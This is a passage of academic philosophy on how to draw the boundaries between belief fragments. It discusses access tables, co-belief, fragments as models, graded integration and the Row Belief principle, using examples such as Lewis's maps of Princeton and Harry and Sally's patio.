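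The engineers' boundary is vague, and which division is better depends on whether one is planning for floods or running buses. But neither division is arbitrary. If the engineers used the bus company's map, they would warn the wrong town when heavy rain fell in the upper western valley. Dividing the farms by whether the owner's surname comes before or after M could produce a sharp boundary, but it would be arbitrary for both purposes.

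The boundary between Lewis's two maps of Princeton can be vague, like the boundary between two valleys. If he stood on the station platform looking towards Nassau Street, it might be unclear which map was guiding him. The right way to group his beliefs also depends on what we want to know. We should group them by access to predict where he will point, but look for copies of a belief to predict what a correction will change. Neither the vague boundary nor the different ways of grouping his beliefs give us reason to doubt that he has two maps.

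Some boundaries are arbitrary, though. For the woman who remembers her childhood house, two access tables had one error each but differed on which of her memories share a fragment. A theorist who wanted to predict her behaviour in general would have no reason to choose one table over the other, although a theorist who cared only about her answers at work would. The sceptic is therefore right about her case, but it doesn't follow that the sceptic is right about Lewis.

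### What could make one division correct?

Many philosophers would reject the premise that nothing determines which criterion is correct. According to Egan, theorists can avoid positing fragments too freely by matching them to the mind's actual architecture or by relying on general constraints on interpreting people.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum distinguish fragments by cognitive architecture. If fragments are real stores, their boundaries exist whether or not anyone has a use for them. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat two stores and one store with limited access alike, so their account doesn't always determine how many fragments there are. Even a clear discovery about storage might not end the dispute. If Lewis turned out to have one store and a search that returned different halves of it, we would still need two maps to explain his pointing.

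Elga and Rayo describe a form of realism that doesn't appeal to architecture. It holds that there is a single objective fact about which access table represents a person's mental state. Radical interpretation, which works out what someone believes and wants from facts about the whole person, might identify that table. They suggest adding their requirements of coverage and systematicity.

Williams develops a theory of this kind in *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief*. He starts with co-belief, a relation between beliefs that a person has in the same mental "space", where they can interact. A fragment is a maximal cluster of co-believed propositions. The correct interpretation of someone specifies both what they believe and which beliefs they co-believe. It is the interpretation that best rationalises their dispositions to act, given their experiences. Rationalising means portraying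 the person as having good reasons for their beliefs and actions, as far as possible.

In an example Williams adapts from Rayo, Harry and Sally have the same four beliefs about a patio:

- it is square;
- one side is 8 metres long;
- another side is 7 metres long;
- its area is 49 square metres.

Harry and Sally both believe that a patio is square, that one side is 7 metres and that an adjacent side is 8 metres. Both buy 49 square metres of paving, but Harry buys 28 metres of fencing and Sally buys 30. Since their beliefs are the same, a list of them can't explain the difference. But Harry should buy 4 × 7 = 28 metres if he co-believes that the patio is square and that one side is 7 metres, and Sally should buy 2 × (7 + 8) = 30 if she co-believes the two lengths.

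Suppose Sally takes it for granted that the patio is a rectangle. The two lengths then imply an area of 56 square metres, so if her fragments are consistent, the one that guides her fencing can't include her belief about the area. Some other fragment must guide her paving. Her purchases don't settle where that fragment's boundaries are, because they fit equally well whether it contains the area alone, the area and the shape, the area and the 7-metre side, or all three.

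Asking Sally for the patio's dimensions while she is in the paving shop might help. If she said "seven by seven", that would count against the area being in a fragment by itself. But her dispositions may never single out one interpretation. Williams allows several interpretations to be "co-correct" when nothing decides between them. In Sally's case, all of them would have different fragments guiding the fencing and the paving, but only some would put the shape in the same fragment as the area. This vagueness would not affect the explanation of her fencing.

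Williams introduces co-belief as a relation between beliefs, but a relation between pairs is as inadequate here as it was for joint use, so co-belief has to apply to whole groups. His interpretationism also makes an assumption about cognitive architecture. According to *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (2021), a person has a core belief only if they are in a distinct, repeatable inner state that plays the role of a belief. A creature could behave just like Sally without having such states.

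Elga and Rayo want access tables to apply to such creatures too. That is a good reason to keep architecture out of the tables, but it makes the choice of table depend more on interpretation, or on the theorist.

### Fragments as models

On the other approach Elga and Rayo describe, the theorist chooses a table by how fruitful it is. Coverage and systematicity are then advice for building good models rather than conditions that the one true table has to meet.

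Pillin (2026), in *Fragmented justification*, distinguishes fragments by a person's circumstances, including their perspective and practical goals. In a Bayesian version, a theorist can let each feature of the model vary between a person's fragments or keep it the same in all of them. These features include background knowledge and the measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim. Four such features give 2⁴ = 16 kinds of model, some more fragmented than others. A theorist could have good reasons to choose one of the 16 for a particular problem, but the approach doesn't require the same choice for the next problem.

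Egan also thinks that how we individuate fragments probably depends on our theoretical purposes and on which differences between people we want to capture. Even so, fragments may be more than models. The engineers draw drainage basins for a purpose, but the water flows downhill whatever that purpose is. Similarly, a theorist who is interested in corrections has a reason to look for stored copies, but can be wrong about how many there are.

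Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a position between realism about stores and treating fragments as mere models. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if using it allows a shorter description of the data than listing them item by item, even if the description contains some errors. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe him as taking beliefs to be explanatory abstractions rather than concrete things in the head. Extended to fragments, his idea implies that they are real when grouping a person's beliefs makes the description much shorter, as it did for the woman with 40 beliefs in four groups. Dennett also allows that two different patterns can be real in the same data, each with its own errors, and that no deeper fact need make one of them correct. If the same holds for fragments, there may be no single correct list of Sally's fragments, though we could still use them to predict what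 she will buy.

One can also give up fragments, as Norby does, but keep the facts about access. There is a similar dispute about mental files. Goodman and Gray argue that people can treat their thoughts as about one thing without having files. Clarke replies in *Mental Filing Systems* that their revision of the theory is misguided.

The grain problem is less serious for a theorist who gives up fragments and only lists which beliefs are available in each condition. Such a theorist can divide the conditions as finely as the evidence allows, because nothing in the account depends on how finely they are divided. But the list doesn't show whether beliefs become available together, as Sally's beliefs about the two lengths might whenever she thinks about the edge of the patio.

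### Connected by degrees

Whether beliefs form a single fragment may be a matter of degree. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo argue that rationality requires ordinary people to engage often in trains of thought that make their states of mind more unified. A person can presumably become more unified without having fewer fragments.

Egan also wants to compare how widely information is available to different people, and notes that counting the fragments that contain it doesn't measure this. A belief in ten fragments that each guide some trivial task may be less widely available than a belief in one fragment that guides nearly everything. Wider availability also isn't always better, since someone driving around Baltimore doesn't need all her beliefs about the streets of New Brunswick.

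To make graded integration exact, let the degree of integration of a set of beliefs be the highest chance, in any type of situation, that all of them guide the person at once. Suppose that on the train, N (the tracks run north–south) and P (the tracks and the street are parallel) guide Lewis together 95 percent of the time. On 2 percent of occasions, E (the street runs east–west) guides him as well. On Nassau Street, the figures are the same with N and E exchanged. We can describe him completely in these terms without counting anything. If we do want fragments, we can set a minimum degree and take the largest sets that reach it:

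| Minimum degree | Lewis's fragments |
|---|---|
| 2% or less | N, E and P together |
| Above 2%, up to 95% | N with P; E with P |
| Above 95% | No two beliefs together |

The exact minimum is arbitrary, but nearly every choice gives the two fragments Lewis described. If someone's degrees were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, however, each small change in the minimum could change the fragments. Fragments would then be like the hospital's age groups, and it would be better to report the degrees themselves.

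The degrees, like co-belief, have to apply to sets of every size, because two people could have the same degree for every pair among three beliefs even if only one of them ever used all three at once.

Without a minimum degree, Lewis's claim that each fragment is consistent has nothing to apply to. The closest replacement, that inconsistent sets always have a degree of zero, is false in Lewis's case because his three beliefs together have a degree of 2 percent. A weaker claim, that inconsistent sets usually have low degrees, is psychologically plausible. But Lewis needed consistency to prevent everything from following logically from what he believed.

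A theory of commitment, such as Williams's, also seems to need a yes-or-no boundary, even if the underlying psychology is graded. Williams's character Ada believes the axioms of arithmetic and also, because of bad testimony, that Fermat's last theorem is false. The axioms imply the theorem, so her beliefs are contradictory, and in classical logic they commit her to every claim. Williams avoids this by saying that people are committed only to what follows from beliefs they co-believe. But suppose her beliefs about arithmetic and Fermat are integrated to a degree of 2 percent. It would be absurd to say that this commits her to everything, and not much better to say that it commits her to everything slightly.

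Elga and Rayo's theory of rational choice has a similar need, because it relies on the probabilities in one row of the table, and degrees of integration don't determine which probabilities those are.

### Does the person believe both?

Boundaries might also seem to determine whether someone holds contradictory beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum discuss a Swedish experiment by Hall and colleagues in which some participants agreed that an action that might harm the innocent can still be morally permissible. The experimenters then secretly changed "permissible" to "forbidden", and some participants missed the change and defended the altered statement. According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, these people hold both attitudes, in fragments that respond to different stimuli.

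Eric Schwitzgebel would describe many mixed cases differently. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues that believing something requires generally acting and reacting as if it were true, so people who sincerely affirm a claim but don't live by it may lack the belief or be in an indeterminate state in between. Elga and Rayo borrow his example of Juliet, who argues sincerely that the races are equally intelligent but makes racist judgements about particular people.

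They think that saying someone "believes both" is at best incomplete. Their witness to a crime relies on one face for one task and a different face for another. The description would apply equally to a second witness with the faces swapped, even though the two witnesses would behave differently at the police station.

Most of this disagreement doesn't depend on exact boundaries. For Lewis to believe both N and E, it is enough that each belief guides a good deal of what he does. Boundaries matter more to whether he believes their conjunction. On his view, he believes a conjunction only if it is true according to one fragment, so if it is vague whether two beliefs share a fragment, it can be vague whether he believes their conjunction. Boundaries could also matter if the fragments were almost completely separate. Egan imagines two agents who control the same body, one during the day and the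 other at night. If they disagreed, neither would have to hold contradictory beliefs. Egan doesn't think it is easy to say when there is one agent and when there are two.

Rows matter most if we define belief in terms of them. Elga and Rayo consider a principle they call Row Belief, on which a person believes *p* if and only if the information that *p* is available to her in some elicitation condition. Lewis tentatively accepted a similar principle for knowledge, and Stalnaker relied on one for belief. The principle is simple and lets a person believe things that are only occasionally available to her. Elga and Rayo reject it, and the difficulty of choosing conditions gives us two more reasons to reject it.

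Under Row Belief, a single extra row can determine whether someone counts as having a belief. Suppose the woman who remembers her childhood house can recall that the hall carpet was red only when she smells a certain furniture polish. A detailed table has a row for that unusual moment, and a shorter but otherwise identical table omits it. Row Belief implies that she believes the carpet was red if we use the detailed table, but not if we use the shorter one.

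Conditions can also supply information. If one condition is that a neighbour has just told her the house burned down, that information is available to her in that condition. Row Belief then implies that she believes it before the neighbour has told her. Aronowitz raises a related worry about Egan's Lucille. Asking Lucille whether the youngest von Trapp child was called Gretl gives her the name, while asking what the child was called does not. Treating both questions simply as conditions hides the difference between recalling the name and being helped to recall it.

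Elga and Rayo's own standard requires a person's whole table to predict enough of the behaviour that goes with a belief. That standard is vague, so Juliet may be a borderline case. But both tables for the woman and her carpet give the same result by that standard, because both predict that she can't describe the carpet, pick out a matching one or correct a photograph with the wrong colours, except perhaps when somebody has been polishing the furniture.
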